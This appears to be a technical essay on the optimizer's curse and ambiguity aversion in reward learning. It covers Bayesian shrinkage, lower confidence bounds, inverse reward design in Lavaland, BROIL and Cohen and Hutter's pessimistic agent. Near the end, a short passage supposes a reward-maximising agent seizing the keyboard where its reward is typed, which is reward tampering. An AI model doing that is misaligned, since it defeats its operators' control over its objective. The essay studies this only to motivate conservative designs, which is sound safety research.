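In their simplest case, three options are all truly worth 0, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is 0 on average, but the person acts on the highest of the three, which is 0.85 on average, so the expected disappointment is 0.85. With thirty options it is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Picking the highest estimate favours options with large positive errors, and the largest error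 tends to be bigger when there are more options.

The effect weakens as the options become easier to tell apart. If the three true values are 1 apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the person picks the best option 73% of the time. If they are 2 apart, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. These numbers come from a correction by Smith and Winkler (2007). Their original paper understated the disappointment as 0.22 and 0.05 because of a simulation error.

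An agent with a proxy reward is subject to the same effect. The proxy's score for a plan estimates the plan's true return, and a planner may compare thousands of plans. The plan with the highest score will tend to be one that the proxy overrates.

A disappointing choice isn't necessarily a bad one, though. In the case of three worthless options, no other choice would have been better. As Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the curse is that a naive estimate of the value is too optimistic, even if the decision itself is fine. *Valuing Winners* (2026) notes that researchers have measured the curse in several ways, including by the gap between the winner's estimate and its true mean. It also notes that someone who only has to choose needs to identify the right option, not estimate its value. Correcting the estimates doesn't change their order if every option has the same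 prior and the same amount of noise, but it can change the choice when some estimates are noisier than others.

### Shrinkage

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior. Let $\mu$ be an option's true value and $V$ its estimate, and suppose

$$\mu \sim N(m, \tau^2), \qquad V \mid \mu \sim N(\mu, \sigma^2)$$

so that $\tau^2$ measures how much true values vary and $\sigma^2$ how noisy the estimate is. By Bayes' rule, the posterior density of $\mu$ is proportional to

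$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(\mu-m)^2}{2\tau^2}-\frac{(V-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

The exponent is quadratic in $\mu$, so the posterior is also normal, and its mean is the value of $\mu$ that maximises the exponent. Setting the derivative to zero gives $(\mu - m)/\tau^2 = (V-\mu)/\sigma^2$, and therefore

$$\hat v = \mathbb{E}[\mu \mid V] = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(V-m)$$

This is shrinkage, in which the estimate moves toward the prior mean, and moves further the noisier it is. $\hat v$ equals $V$ when there is no noise and $m$ when the noise is unlimited, as with Alice's robot and lava.

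Now let the agent choose the option $i^*$ with the highest posterior mean $\hat v_i$, given all the estimates $V$. Once $V$ is known, $i^*$ is fixed, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\mu_{i^*} \mid V] = \hat v_{i^*} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}[\hat v_{i^*} - \mu_{i^*}] = 0$$

The expected disappointment is zero. The original estimates lack this property because they are unbiased given the true values, but the person choosing knows the estimates, not the true values. Any other option $j$ has an expected true value of $\hat v_j \le \hat v_{i^*}$, so no other rule, including a more cautious one, can raise the expected true return under the agent's own beliefs. Neither step assumes normal distributions or independent errors, so the result holds for any correct posterior.

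The guarantee holds on average over true values drawn from the prior, not for each set of true values separately. If all three options are worth 0 and the prior variance is 1, shrinkage halves every estimate, but the expected disappointment is still 0.42. Other draws from the prior compensate because their true values turn out better than the agent expected.

### Two plans under a proxy reward

Suppose the true returns of plans have a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Plan A stays on terrain like that in the training environment, and the proxy scores it at 3 with a noise variance of 1. Plan B crosses less familiar terrain and scores 3.5 with a noise variance of 4.

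$$\hat v_A = \frac{1}{1+1}\times 3 = 1.5, \qquad \hat v_B = \frac{1}{1+4}\times 3.5 = 0.7$$

An agent that takes the proxy literally picks B, while an agent that maximises expected return picks A, which has a much higher expected return. The second agent needs no aversion to ambiguity to make this choice. It is only discounting weak evidence, though an observer might well describe it as cautious about unfamiliar terrain.

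Adding ambiguity aversion lowers the values again. The posterior variance is $\tau^2\sigma^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$, which is 0.5 for A and 0.8 for B. With a normal posterior and an exponential $\varphi$, the certainty equivalent is the posterior mean minus $\alpha/2$ times the posterior variance. At $\alpha = 1$, this is 1.25 for A and 0.3 for B, so the agent still prefers A to B. But if a plan C has a return of exactly 1.3, the ambiguity-averse agent takes C over A and gives up 0.2 in expected return. The posterior mean had already halved A's score to account for noise, and the ambiguity penalty lowers it again for the same noise.

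A defender of ambiguity aversion can answer that shrinkage corrects an estimate, while the penalty expresses a dislike of the uncertainty that remains. That position is coherent, but it means the optimizer's curse is no argument for the penalty, because shrinkage has already removed the curse by the time the agent applies the penalty.

An agent that plans with the average reward $\bar R$ under its reward posterior already corrects for the optimizer's curse, because the expected returns it compares are posterior means. In the three-action example, the lava field's value of 5 is one of these means. If 5 seems too high for a route Alice never considered, the neutral response is to revise the even odds that produced it.

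### Where the prior comes from

The proof assumes that the agent's prior is correct. If the prior mean is higher than the mean of the distribution that the true values come from, the agent will again be disappointed on average. An error in the prior mean passes into the posterior mean with weight $\sigma^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$, which is one half for plan A and four fifths for plan B. The noisiest options therefore depend most on the prior, and they also most need correcting. If the prior mean should have been −2, the correct values are 0.5 for A and −0.9 for B, so an agent that expected 1.5 from A will be disappointed by 1 on average.

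The noise variance matters just as much. If an agent assumes that B's noise variance is 1 instead of 4, it values B at 1.75 and picks B over A.

One way to get a prior is to estimate it from the options themselves. Smith and Winkler use a hierarchical model, which treats the prior's mean and variance as unknown and learns them from the whole set of estimates. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example of how this can work. One box has an accurate label of 50 gold coins. Nine others have labels of 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, each of which can be off by up to 19 coins either way. These nine labels have a mean of 48.6 and a variance of about 72, and the labelling errors alone have a variance of 66.5. That leaves only about 5 for real differences between the boxes, so the estimate for the box with the highest label shrinks from 60 to about 49. The box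 with 50 is therefore the better choice, and the commenter had in fact put 45 coins in each of the other nine.

Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, report that their hybrid form of shrinkage reduced bias more than existing methods, both in simulations and in real evaluations at Meta Platforms, even when its modelling assumptions were substantially wrong. A company that runs many experiments can learn from them what a typical effect looks like, but a robot that encounters lava for the first time has no comparable record of how designers feel about terrain they forgot to mention.

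Scores also can't reveal an error that they all share. If the proxy overrates every plan by 2, its scores look just like those of an unbiased proxy in a world where every plan is better by 2.

### Systematic errors and heavy tails

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show how badly a systematic error can mislead an optimiser. In one of their examples, the outcome of a treatment rises in a straight line as the dose goes from 0 to a threshold, here set at 0.99, then falls to zero at a dose of 1. An analyst fits a straight line through the origin, and its typical error is only about 6% of the highest possible outcome. But the line keeps rising, so the analyst picks a dose of 1 and predicts 99.5% of the highest possible outcome, when the true outcome is zero. The example has no noise and unlimited data, so checking the model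 by fitting a second one on fresh data would give the same line and the same wrong prediction.

They also simulated assigning refugees to cities in a setting where no assignment could beat a random one. A standard method still estimated employment gains of around 60%.

A proxy reward can fail in the same way. It may be accurate for nearly everything the designer looked at but badly wrong in a small region that the optimiser then steers toward. Bastani and colleagues find that regularisation, the common practice of pulling a model's estimates toward zero where data are scarce, can cause this problem. Regularisation helps only if it pulls estimates toward the right values. If the training data contain no lava, a regularised reward model will typically give lava a weight of zero, which is too high if Alice hates it.

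Ordinary pessimism doesn't solve this either. If an agent subtracts a margin for sampling error, the margin in the dose example is zero, because the data are unlimited, and the agent still picks a dose of 1. Neither a neutral agent nor a pessimistic one can respond to a possibility that its hypotheses leave out, so it would help to include a sudden drop among them. The neutral agent would then average over the chance of a drop, and the pessimistic agent would give it extra weight.

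Occasional very large errors cause a different problem. Suppose the prior is again normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the proxy's noise variance is usually 1, but in 1% of cases the proxy malfunctions and the noise has a standard deviation of 100. A plan that scores 3 is still worth 1.5, as before. A plan that scores 6 is worth only about 1.4, because the score is about as likely to come from a malfunction as from a good plan. A score of 10 almost certainly comes from a malfunction, so the plan is worth almost exactly 0. An agent that assumed purely normal noise would value that plan at 5 and choose it.

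Averaging over rewards gives the right answer if the agent models the noise correctly, but a slightly wrong model of rare errors can make the agent pick the option with the worst error. An agent that searches enough options will find those errors. Experiments are needed to show how often this happens with real reward models, including those for language models.

### Lower confidence bounds

Agents often have no defensible prior. A popular rule for this situation comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of past data and can't run new trials. For each action, the agent computes a lower confidence bound (LCB), which is the action's average reward in the data minus a margin that is larger for actions with less data. It then picks the action with the highest bound.

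*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) motivates the rule with a problem in which the best action always gives a reward of ½, and every other action gives 1 with probability ¼ and 0 otherwise. Suppose the data contain 1,000 trials of the best action and one trial of each of nine others. There is a 92% chance that at least one of the nine gave a reward of 1. In that case, an agent that picks the action with the highest observed average will choose one whose true mean is ¼.

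Their margin for an action with $N(a)$ trials is

$$b(a) = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2k/\delta)}{2N(a)}}$$

where $k$ is the number of actions and $\delta$ is the accepted probability that some margin is too small. With $\delta = 0.05$, the best action's bound is $0.5 - 0.05 = 0.45$. An action that paid 1 in its only trial has a bound of $1 - 1.73 = -0.73$, so the agent makes the right choice.

The general reason this works appears in a result that Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove for anyone who optimises a proxy. Let $f$ be the true objective, $\hat f$ the proxy, $x^*$ the truly best option and $\hat x$ the option that the proxy ranks first. In a slightly simplified form, the result is

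$$f(x^*) - f(\hat x) \;\le\; \underbrace{f(x^*) - \hat f(x^*)}_{\text{underestimate of the best option}} \;+\; \underbrace{\max_x\,\big[\hat f(x) - f(x)\big]}_{\text{largest overestimate of any option}}$$

Underestimating bad options does no harm, but overestimating even one can lead to a bad choice. Buckman and colleagues argue that in realistic problems bad policies vastly outnumber good ones and most have little data behind them, so a naive optimiser will usually find a bad policy that looks good.

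If $\hat f$ is a valid lower bound for every option, the second term can't be positive. The loss is then at most the amount by which the bound underestimates the best option. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, conclude that in practice the agent needs good data on only one good option. If there is little data on the best option, the agent is still guaranteed to do nearly as well as any well-tested alternative. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, call coverage of one optimal policy "arguably the weakest assumption" that suffices for learning the best achievable value.

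The guarantee requires that the bounds hold for all options at once and that some good option have plenty of data. The margin above covers only sampling error in independent trials, so a systematic error in a proxy reward violates the first condition. Alice's robot has no trials with lava, so any bound on her view of it has to come from an assumption about how much she could mind it.

A suitable prior could also have solved the ten-action problem. Suppose the agent initially believes that every chance of winning from 0 to 1 is equally likely. One win in one trial then raises its estimate for that action from ½ to ⅔, which is above the best action's ½, so choosing by posterior mean fails. If the prior is instead a Beta(1,3) distribution, whose mean is the correct ¼, the estimate rises only to 0.4 and the agent chooses correctly. The lower bound gets the same result even if no one knows that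 untested actions usually have a ¼ chance of winning.

### Pessimism, optimism and the worst case

That might suggest that pessimism is the safe default for anyone without a prior. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, show that this depends on what the worst case includes. They study rules that choose the action with the highest

$$\hat\mu_i + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}}$$

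where $\hat\mu_i$ is the average reward of action $i$ over $n_i$ trials. A negative $\alpha$ gives a lower confidence bound. Zero gives the greedy rule, which goes by the average alone, and a positive $\alpha$ gives an optimistic rule that favours poorly tested actions.

A rule is minimax optimal if no other rule has a smaller expected loss in the worst case. Xiao and colleagues prove that for every $\alpha$ within a standard range, positive or negative, the rule is minimax optimal up to constants and a factor that grows only with the square root of a logarithm. They assume that mean rewards lie between 0 and 1, trials are independent and the noise has no heavy tails.

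The result seems to contradict the ten-action problem, where the greedy rule fails badly. But Rashidinejad and colleagues consider only problems in which the best action has a good share of the data, whereas Xiao and colleagues fix the number of trials for each action and let any action be the best, including the one with the fewest trials. For every world in which the untested action is much worse than the familiar one, there is then another in which it is much better. Optimism loses heavily in the first and pessimism in the second, so their worst cases are about equally bad.

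Outside the worst case, the pessimistic rule does well if at least one good action has many trials, and the optimistic rule does well if all the bad actions do. Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule comes close to the best achievable result on every problem. But they find a reason to favour pessimism when chance decides which actions get a lot of data, because it is then more likely that one good action is well tested than that all the bad ones are. When a random five of ten actions are well tested, their bound on the loss is lower for the pessimistic rule at least 99.6% of the time. In simulations, the pessimistic rule did better on almost all problems with many actions. With two actions, neither rule had an advantage. They also show that pessimism is close to optimal if one judges each loss relative to how hard it is to estimate the best action's value.

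I would count the first argument as support for averaging, since it compares the rules' typical performance over a distribution of problems.

 So a neutral agent can accept that pessimism usually wins, as long as it also believes that past data probably cover something good.

More specific knowledge about the data can justify a different rule. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that if the best action makes up more than half of the trials, as it might when an expert produced the data, the agent should copy the most frequent action. Its expected loss then falls exponentially with the amount of data, while their guaranteed limit on the loss from using the lower bound falls only with the inverse square root of that amount. They also prove that no single margin is best for both such data and more mixed data.

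### Correcting a belief and expressing an attitude

Without a prior, we can rank plans by a lower bound, which is the raw score minus some multiple $\kappa$ of the noise's standard deviation. The standard deviation is 1 for plan A and 2 for plan B, so A gets $3 - \kappa$ and B gets $3.5 - 2\kappa$. A ranks higher for any $\kappa$ above 0.5, as it did under shrinkage.

It does so because the prior mean of 0 was well below both scores. If plans typically returned 5, the posterior means would be 4 for A and 4.7 for B, and the penalty would pick the wrong plan. Using a lower bound instead of a prior therefore means assuming that options which look good on little evidence are usually worse than they look. This is often reasonable for a robot that searches through many strange plans. An engineer who assumes this is still trying to get the highest expected return.

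The penalty expresses a taste if the agent would keep it after getting a posterior it fully accepts. Shrinkage and penalties treat low scores differently. Shrinkage raises a plan's score of −3 with a noise variance of 4 to −0.6, because a very bad score based on weak evidence is probably too low. A penalty of one standard deviation lowers it to −5. An agent with correct beliefs will find that its chosen plans turn out as well as it expected on average, but if it subtracts a further penalty, they will turn out better on average than the values it gave them.

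Ambiguity aversion lowers expected return. *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (2023) calls lower confidence bounds "inherently unsuitable" for minimising Bayesian regret, the loss compared with the best option when the agent's posterior describes the possible true values. It constructs problems in which choosing the option with the highest posterior mean gives far lower regret, and in which raising the penalty for uncertainty beyond a certain point increases regret. Some critics separately object that ambiguity aversion is irrational over time.

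The neutral agent therefore has a good argument whenever its posterior is trustworthy. The prior and the noise are given for plans A and B, so extra caution only lowers expected return. But the value of 5 for the lava field comes from even odds that nobody has checked, and the proof that averaging is best assumes they are correct.

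## The case for guarding against the worst reward hypotheses

An agent that can't check its odds can instead look for actions that are tolerable under every plausible reward hypothesis, while still accepting ordinary risk in outcomes. The case for this is that a mistaken reward can do more damage than bad luck. In the three-action example, the agent takes the wet slope and refuses the lava field, although both have an expected return of 5.

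### Why a mistaken reward is worse than bad luck

Suppose a thousand copies of Alice's robot each make one crossing. If they all take the wet slope, about half of them slip, and the average return will almost certainly be between 4.5 and 5.5. If they all cross the lava field, the average is either 10 or 0, because the copies are either all right or all wrong about what Alice wants. Adding more copies narrows the range of likely averages on the slope but not on the lava field.

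This gives a reason for ambiguity aversion that doesn't depend on distrusting the posterior. Let $G_1, \dots, G_n$ be the returns of $n$ runs that share a reward but have independent luck, and suppose their owner has a concave utility $u$ for the average return. By the law of large numbers, as $n$ grows,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[u\Big(\frac{G_1+\dots+G_n}{n}\Big)\Big] \;\to\; \mathbb{E}_R\,u\big(\mathbb{E}[G\mid R]\big)$$

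The right-hand side is the formula for an agent averse only to ambiguity, with $u$ in place of $\varphi$. An owner who dislikes any spread in the fleet's average should therefore want each robot to be neutral toward risk in outcomes but averse to ambiguity about which reward is true. The argument is weaker if Alice can recall the other 999 robots after seeing the first one on lava, and it doesn't apply to a robot that makes only one crossing.

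Some losses are also permanent. A self-driving car can't make up for a deadly crash by driving more safely afterwards. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, point out that nearly all theory of sequential decisions assumes that an agent can recover from any error, which makes it reasonable to try everything once. In their model, an agent meets a new situation in each round. It can abstain and get a reward of 0, or act and get a reward that is at most 1 but has no lower limit. The reward for acting is positive in familiar situations and changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance from them. They prove that if the expected distance is infinite, there is a reward function under which any agent that always acts in the first round has an infinite expected loss.

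A neutral agent can accept all this, because its average also includes huge losses. But when mistakes are irreversible, the agent can't learn by trial and error, so it has to rely on its initial prior.

That prior may be wrong, and a planner that searches widely tends to find the plans its reward overrates. Averaging over reward hypotheses corrects only for errors that the posterior allows for. Suppose the probability that Alice minds lava should be 50%, but the robot puts it at 1%. A neutral robot then values the lava field at 9.9 instead of 5. A maxmin robot ignores the probability, so this error doesn't affect its choice as long as the hypothesis that Alice minds lava is on its list.

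### The worst case per trajectory and per step

In inverse reward design, the robot draws a sample of weights $w_1, \dots, w_N$ from its reward posterior and plans against the worst of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. One takes the worst case once for the whole trajectory $\xi$:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\; \min_i\; w_i^\top \phi(\xi)$$

The other takes it separately for each state $s_t$ along the way:

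$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\; \sum_{s_t \in \xi} \min_i\; w_i^\top \phi(s_t)$$

Suppose the robot knows that Alice minds either lava or moss, but not both. A cell of either terrain is worth 6 if she doesn't mind it and 0 if she does, and a road cell is always worth 2. The robot can take two steps on the road, or one on lava and one on moss.

| Route | If Alice minds lava | If Alice minds moss | Worst case per trajectory | Worst case per step |
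|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, then moss | $0+6=6$ | $6+0=6$ | $6$ | $0+0=0$ |
| Road, then road | $2+2=4$ | $2+2=4$ | $4$ | $2+2=4$ |

The per-trajectory robot crosses the lava and the moss, as a neutral robot would. The per-step robot stays on the road because it plans as if Alice minded both terrains, even though it knows she doesn't mind both.

The per-step rule is at least as pessimistic about every trajectory as the per-trajectory rule, because a sum of minimums can never exceed the minimum of the sums. It effectively lets the true reward change from one step to the next. This freedom is related to rectangularity, which matters for whether an agent keeps to its plans. The per-step rule is also easier to compute because it gives each state a single pessimistic reward, so any standard planning method will work. The per-trajectory rule needs a special method based on linear programming.

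Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this risk-averse planning. In economists' terms, however, it is ambiguity aversion, because the minimum is over reward hypotheses, not chance outcomes.

The worst case depends on each hypothesis's zero point, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured rewards relative to a reference point and compared three options. With the initial state as the reference, the robot tends to stay put when it is very unsure. With the average features from training, it tends to imitate its training behaviour. The third reference was a measure of how much reward the whole environment offers under each hypothesis. The training average worked best. They attribute this to the test maps usually still having a route like those in training, and they expect the best choice to vary with the situation.

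### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their robot in Lavaland, a grid world based on the story of Alice. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They measured the fraction of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell and compared it with the fraction for a robot that took the proxy reward literally.

In two simple versions, the robot had ready-made terrain features. One had a feature for lava that was never active in training, and the other used the pair of sensors that agree in training and disagree on lava. Two harder versions had no terrain features, and each cell instead produced 50 numbers drawn from a distribution that depended on its terrain. The proxy was meant to give +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either fitted a linear reward directly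 to the raw numbers from 1,000 examples of these terrains, or trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target and attached the rewards to the labels.

The cautious robot avoided lava much more reliably than the literal one in the simple versions, and the results with raw numbers were similar. It needed no feature for lava, because rewards that penalised lava's unusual readings fitted the proxy as well as rewards that didn't. The classifier version was much harder for every method. When a map had several lava cells, the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one as a target.

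In a preliminary comparison, the per-step minimum did substantially better than the per-trajectory one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that this comes from working with a limited sample of hypotheses. The per-step rule works if each terrain looks bad under at least one sampled hypothesis, but the per-trajectory rule works only if every terrain looks bad under the same one. Suppose the robot samples ten hypotheses about five doubtful terrains, and each terrain has an independent 50% chance of being bad under each hypothesis. There is a 99.5% chance that every terrain is bad in at least one hypothesis, but only a 27% chance that all five are bad in the same one. If this explanation is right, the advantage might disappear with a complete list of hypotheses.

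The experiments provide only limited evidence for ambiguity aversion. The planner chooses one definite trajectory, so the outcome does not depend on chance, and a robot averse to all spread in the return could have avoided the lava for the same reason. The unfamiliar terrain was always bad, and the measure counted only contact with it, so a robot that never moved would have scored perfectly. The main comparison also did not include a robot that planned with the average of the reward posterior, so it is hard to tell how much planning for the worst case helped beyond the inference itself.

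*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes that last comparison in a small grid world with one tile of unknown reward. An expert's demonstration is consistent with both crossing the tile and going round it. Planning with the average reward gives crossing a value of 8.0 and going round 5.2, so the agent crosses. If the agent subtracts two standard deviations of the posterior, the value of crossing falls to 2.7 and the agent goes round. The example shows that the agent's attitude to uncertainty can change its action even when the posterior stays the same. It doesn't show which action is right, because the tile's true reward is unknown.

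### BROIL and conditional value at risk

Planning only for the worst reward hypothesis ignores how probable each hypothesis is and what is at stake. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) contrasts a car that detects a strange object on the road with a robot vacuum that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern. The car should treat the object as a hazard, but the vacuum would be too cautious if it avoided every patch of red floor because it might be lava.

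Their method, BROIL, lets the designer set the degree of caution. Let $\rho(\pi, R)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ if $R$ is the true reward. BROIL looks for the policy with the highest

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_R[\rho(\pi,R)] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[\rho(\pi,R)]$$

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is here the average of $\rho$ over the worst $1-\alpha$ of the reward posterior, which is the worst 5% when $\alpha = 0.95$. The agent is neutral at $\lambda = 1$ and considers only the worst cases at $\lambda = 0$.

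The order of the steps matters. BROIL averages over chance within each hypothesis and then takes CVaR across the hypotheses. The engineer who accidentally built a lava-crossing robot did the reverse. With $\alpha = 0.5$, BROIL scores the wet slope at 5, the dry road at 4 and the lava field at $5\lambda$. It ranks the lava field above the dry road only if $\lambda$ is above 0.8, and it ranks the wet slope first for any $\lambda$ below 1.

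When the environment has a finite list of states and known transition probabilities, a linear program finds the best policy. Instead of choosing the policy directly, the program chooses $u(s,a)$, the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The return under each sampled reward $R_i$ is then linear in $u$:

$$\rho_i = \sum_{s,a} u(s,a)\,R_i(s,a)$$

If $p_i$ is the probability of $R_i$, the program maximises

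$$\lambda \sum_i p_i \rho_i + (1-\lambda)\Big(\sigma - \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\sum_i p_i \max(0,\, \sigma - \rho_i)\Big)$$

over $\sigma$ and all $u \ge 0$ that satisfy, for every state $s$,

$$\sum_a u(s,a) = p_0(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\,u(s',a')$$

The constraint requires the visits to each state to equal the starts there, $p_0(s)$, plus the discounted arrivals from earlier steps. The large bracket equals CVaR at the optimal $\sigma$, which is the cutoff between the worst cases and the rest. Dividing $u(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$ gives the probability of each action there. BROIL applies caution to the return of the whole policy, so it avoids the extra pessimism of the per-step minimum, and it still runs in polynomial time.

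Brown and colleagues also describe a version that replaces $\rho(\pi,R)$ with $\rho(\pi,R)-\rho(\pi_E,R)$, the margin over a demonstrator's policy $\pi_E$. This helps with arbitrary zeros, because a constant added to every reward under one hypothesis cancels.

The first test of BROIL used an ageing machine whose owner can replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing is cheaper on average but has a small chance of being very expensive, and this risk grows as the machine ages. With 2,000 sampled rewards and $\alpha = 0.99$, the neutral policy never replaces anything. At $\lambda = 0$, the policy sometimes replaces parts in the two middle stages and always does in the last. Intermediate values of $\lambda$ reduced expected return a little and improved the worst cases a lot.

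The other test used a grid of white and red cells, with a demonstration that stays on white and doesn't reveal how bad red is. The neutral policy takes a shortcut through red. At $\lambda = 0$, the version evaluated relative to the demonstrator avoids red entirely, but the version based on plain returns still crosses one red cell, because white cells may be penalized too and the detour crosses more of them. So even an agent that considers only the worst cases may enter unfamiliar cells if the rewards of the familiar ones are also uncertain.

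On this grid, both versions of BROIL did better than two methods that tried to match the demonstrator's features, one maxmin and one neutral. But Brown and colleagues scored all the methods on the same posterior that BROIL had optimised against, so the result shows that BROIL achieves its own objective without showing that the objective is the right one.

### Learned policies and a true reward

The linear program can't handle continuous states or unknown transition probabilities. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, adapt BROIL to policy gradient methods, which improve a policy by repeatedly adjusting its parameters in the direction that raises its return. At each update, the agent runs its current policy and scores the same trajectories under every sampled reward. It then gives reward $R_i$ the weight

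$$p_i\Big(\lambda + \frac{1-\lambda}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbf{1}[\rho_i \le \sigma^*]\Big)$$

where $\sigma^*$ is again the cutoff for the worst cases and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for hypotheses at or below it and 0 for the others. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.95$, a hypothesis among the worst cases counts 21 times as much as an equally probable one outside them. As the policy improves under some hypotheses, others may become the worst, and the weights shift to them.

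In a navigation task, Javed and colleagues placed grey regions in the agent's way that were slightly beneficial on average but had a 5% chance of being disastrous. Agents with a high $\lambda$ went straight through the regions, and agents with a low $\lambda$ avoided them almost entirely. Very low values could make training unstable. In this task, the policy trained with $\lambda = 0$ had a lower expected return and worse results in the bad cases than the one trained with $\lambda = 0.2$.

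In other experiments, the agents had to infer a true reward, known to the experimenters, from comparisons between demonstrations. In one, a robot had to collect trash in a white area and stay out of a grey border, with only three comparisons to learn from.

| Method | Trash collected | Steps in the grey border |
|---|---|---|
| BROIL with policy gradients | 8.4 | 0.1 |
| Planning with the average reward | 1.6 | 1.2 |
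| Risk-averse imitation (averse to chance only) | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Copying the demonstrated actions | 3.4 | 2.7 |

The most informative comparison is between BROIL and the robot that planned with the average reward, because both used the same kind of posterior. The average reward gave about equal weight to being in the white area and to picking up trash, so that robot had little incentive to do more than stay in the white area. BROIL also had to do well under hypotheses in which being in the white area had negative reward, which required collecting trash, so in this case caution made the robot more active.

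The comparison with risk-averse imitation is the most relevant to the difference between ambiguity and chance. That method applies CVaR to the trajectories produced by chance but uses a single learned reward, so it doesn't protect against that reward being wrong. Unlike BROIL, it also imitates behaviour instead of planning with inferred rewards, so its poor result isn't entirely due to guarding against chance instead of ambiguity.

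In the video game Boxing, BROIL scored 23.9, while no other method scored above 1.7. The reported values of $\lambda$, 0.8 for the trash task and 0.3 for Boxing, were the best ones found. A designer who doesn't know the true reward can't choose $\lambda$ this way. The results also don't refute the case for averaging, because they come from a few tasks with one true reward each, and that case concerns the average over all the rewards possible under the posterior.

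### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

BROIL needs the dangerous possibility to appear among its sampled rewards. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that avoids dangers nobody has specified. Its hypotheses are world-models, which predict both what the agent will observe and what reward it will receive. The agent ranks them by posterior probability, keeps the most probable ones until they cover more than a fraction $\beta$ of the total, and follows

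$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi\; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V^\pi_\nu$$

where $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ is the set it kept and $V^\pi_\nu$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under model $\nu$. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the designer's skill in inverse reward design.) Chance within each model still enters only through an average. If four models have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%, an agent with $\beta = 0.95$ guards against the first three and ignores the fourth.

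The agent can also defer to a mentor, who then chooses the action. It defers more often when the mentor might earn much more than the agent's worst case, and always when that worst case is 0, the lowest possible. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's own policy eventually earns at least as much as the mentor's and that the probability of deferring falls to zero.

Their safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has never happened and that is computationally simple enough for the agent's models to detect. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time by its own action is at least

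$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true world-model $\mu$. The constant $c_E$ relates $w(\mu)$ to the prior of a more pessimistic model $\mu_E$, which matches $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever.

The proof works because the two models make identical predictions until $E$ happens, so no observation before then can change their relative odds. The robot's posterior on lava stays at its prior for much the same reason. If $\beta$ is high enough, $\mu_E$ always remains in the agent's set. Any policy that causes $E$ immediately is worth 0 under $\mu_E$, so its worst case is 0. The agent will therefore choose a policy with a better worst case, or defer to the mentor if there is none.

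Nobody has to define $E$ or recognise it as a disaster. But the required pessimism can be extreme. If $w(\mu) = 0.1$ and $c_E = 0.01$, a 99% guarantee requires $\beta = 0.99999$. Letting the mentor act for a long initial period can help by raising the probability of the true model before the agent acts alone. The theorem also assumes that the true world is among the agent's models, and an agent with a rich set of models would be impossible to compute. Harmless or useful events can also count as unprecedented.

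Cohen and Hutter also apply the idea informally to the reward itself. Suppose that in one model the reward is whatever number someone types at a keyboard, and in another it is how satisfied the operators are. A neutral agent might seize the keyboard to find out which model is true. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models would predict that seizing the keyboard does badly under the second. They present this argument as motivation and do not prove it.

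*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) also relies on a mentor, but it measures success by the agent's total shortfall relative to the mentor. The goal is for this total to shrink toward zero as the run gets longer. A small average error isn't good enough because the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its chances at each step. With a 99% chance per step, it gets through 100 steps only 37% of the time. Cohen and Hutter, by contrast, give no bound on how quickly their agent catches up with its mentor.

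### Worst cases with and without a posterior

*Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the posterior but applies a risk measure such as CVaR again at every step, as if the unknown facts could change between steps. This is a milder version of taking the minimum at each step, and it can be pessimistic in the same way. For the route over lava and moss, CVaR over the worst half gives 0 when applied at each step and 6 when applied once to the whole route.

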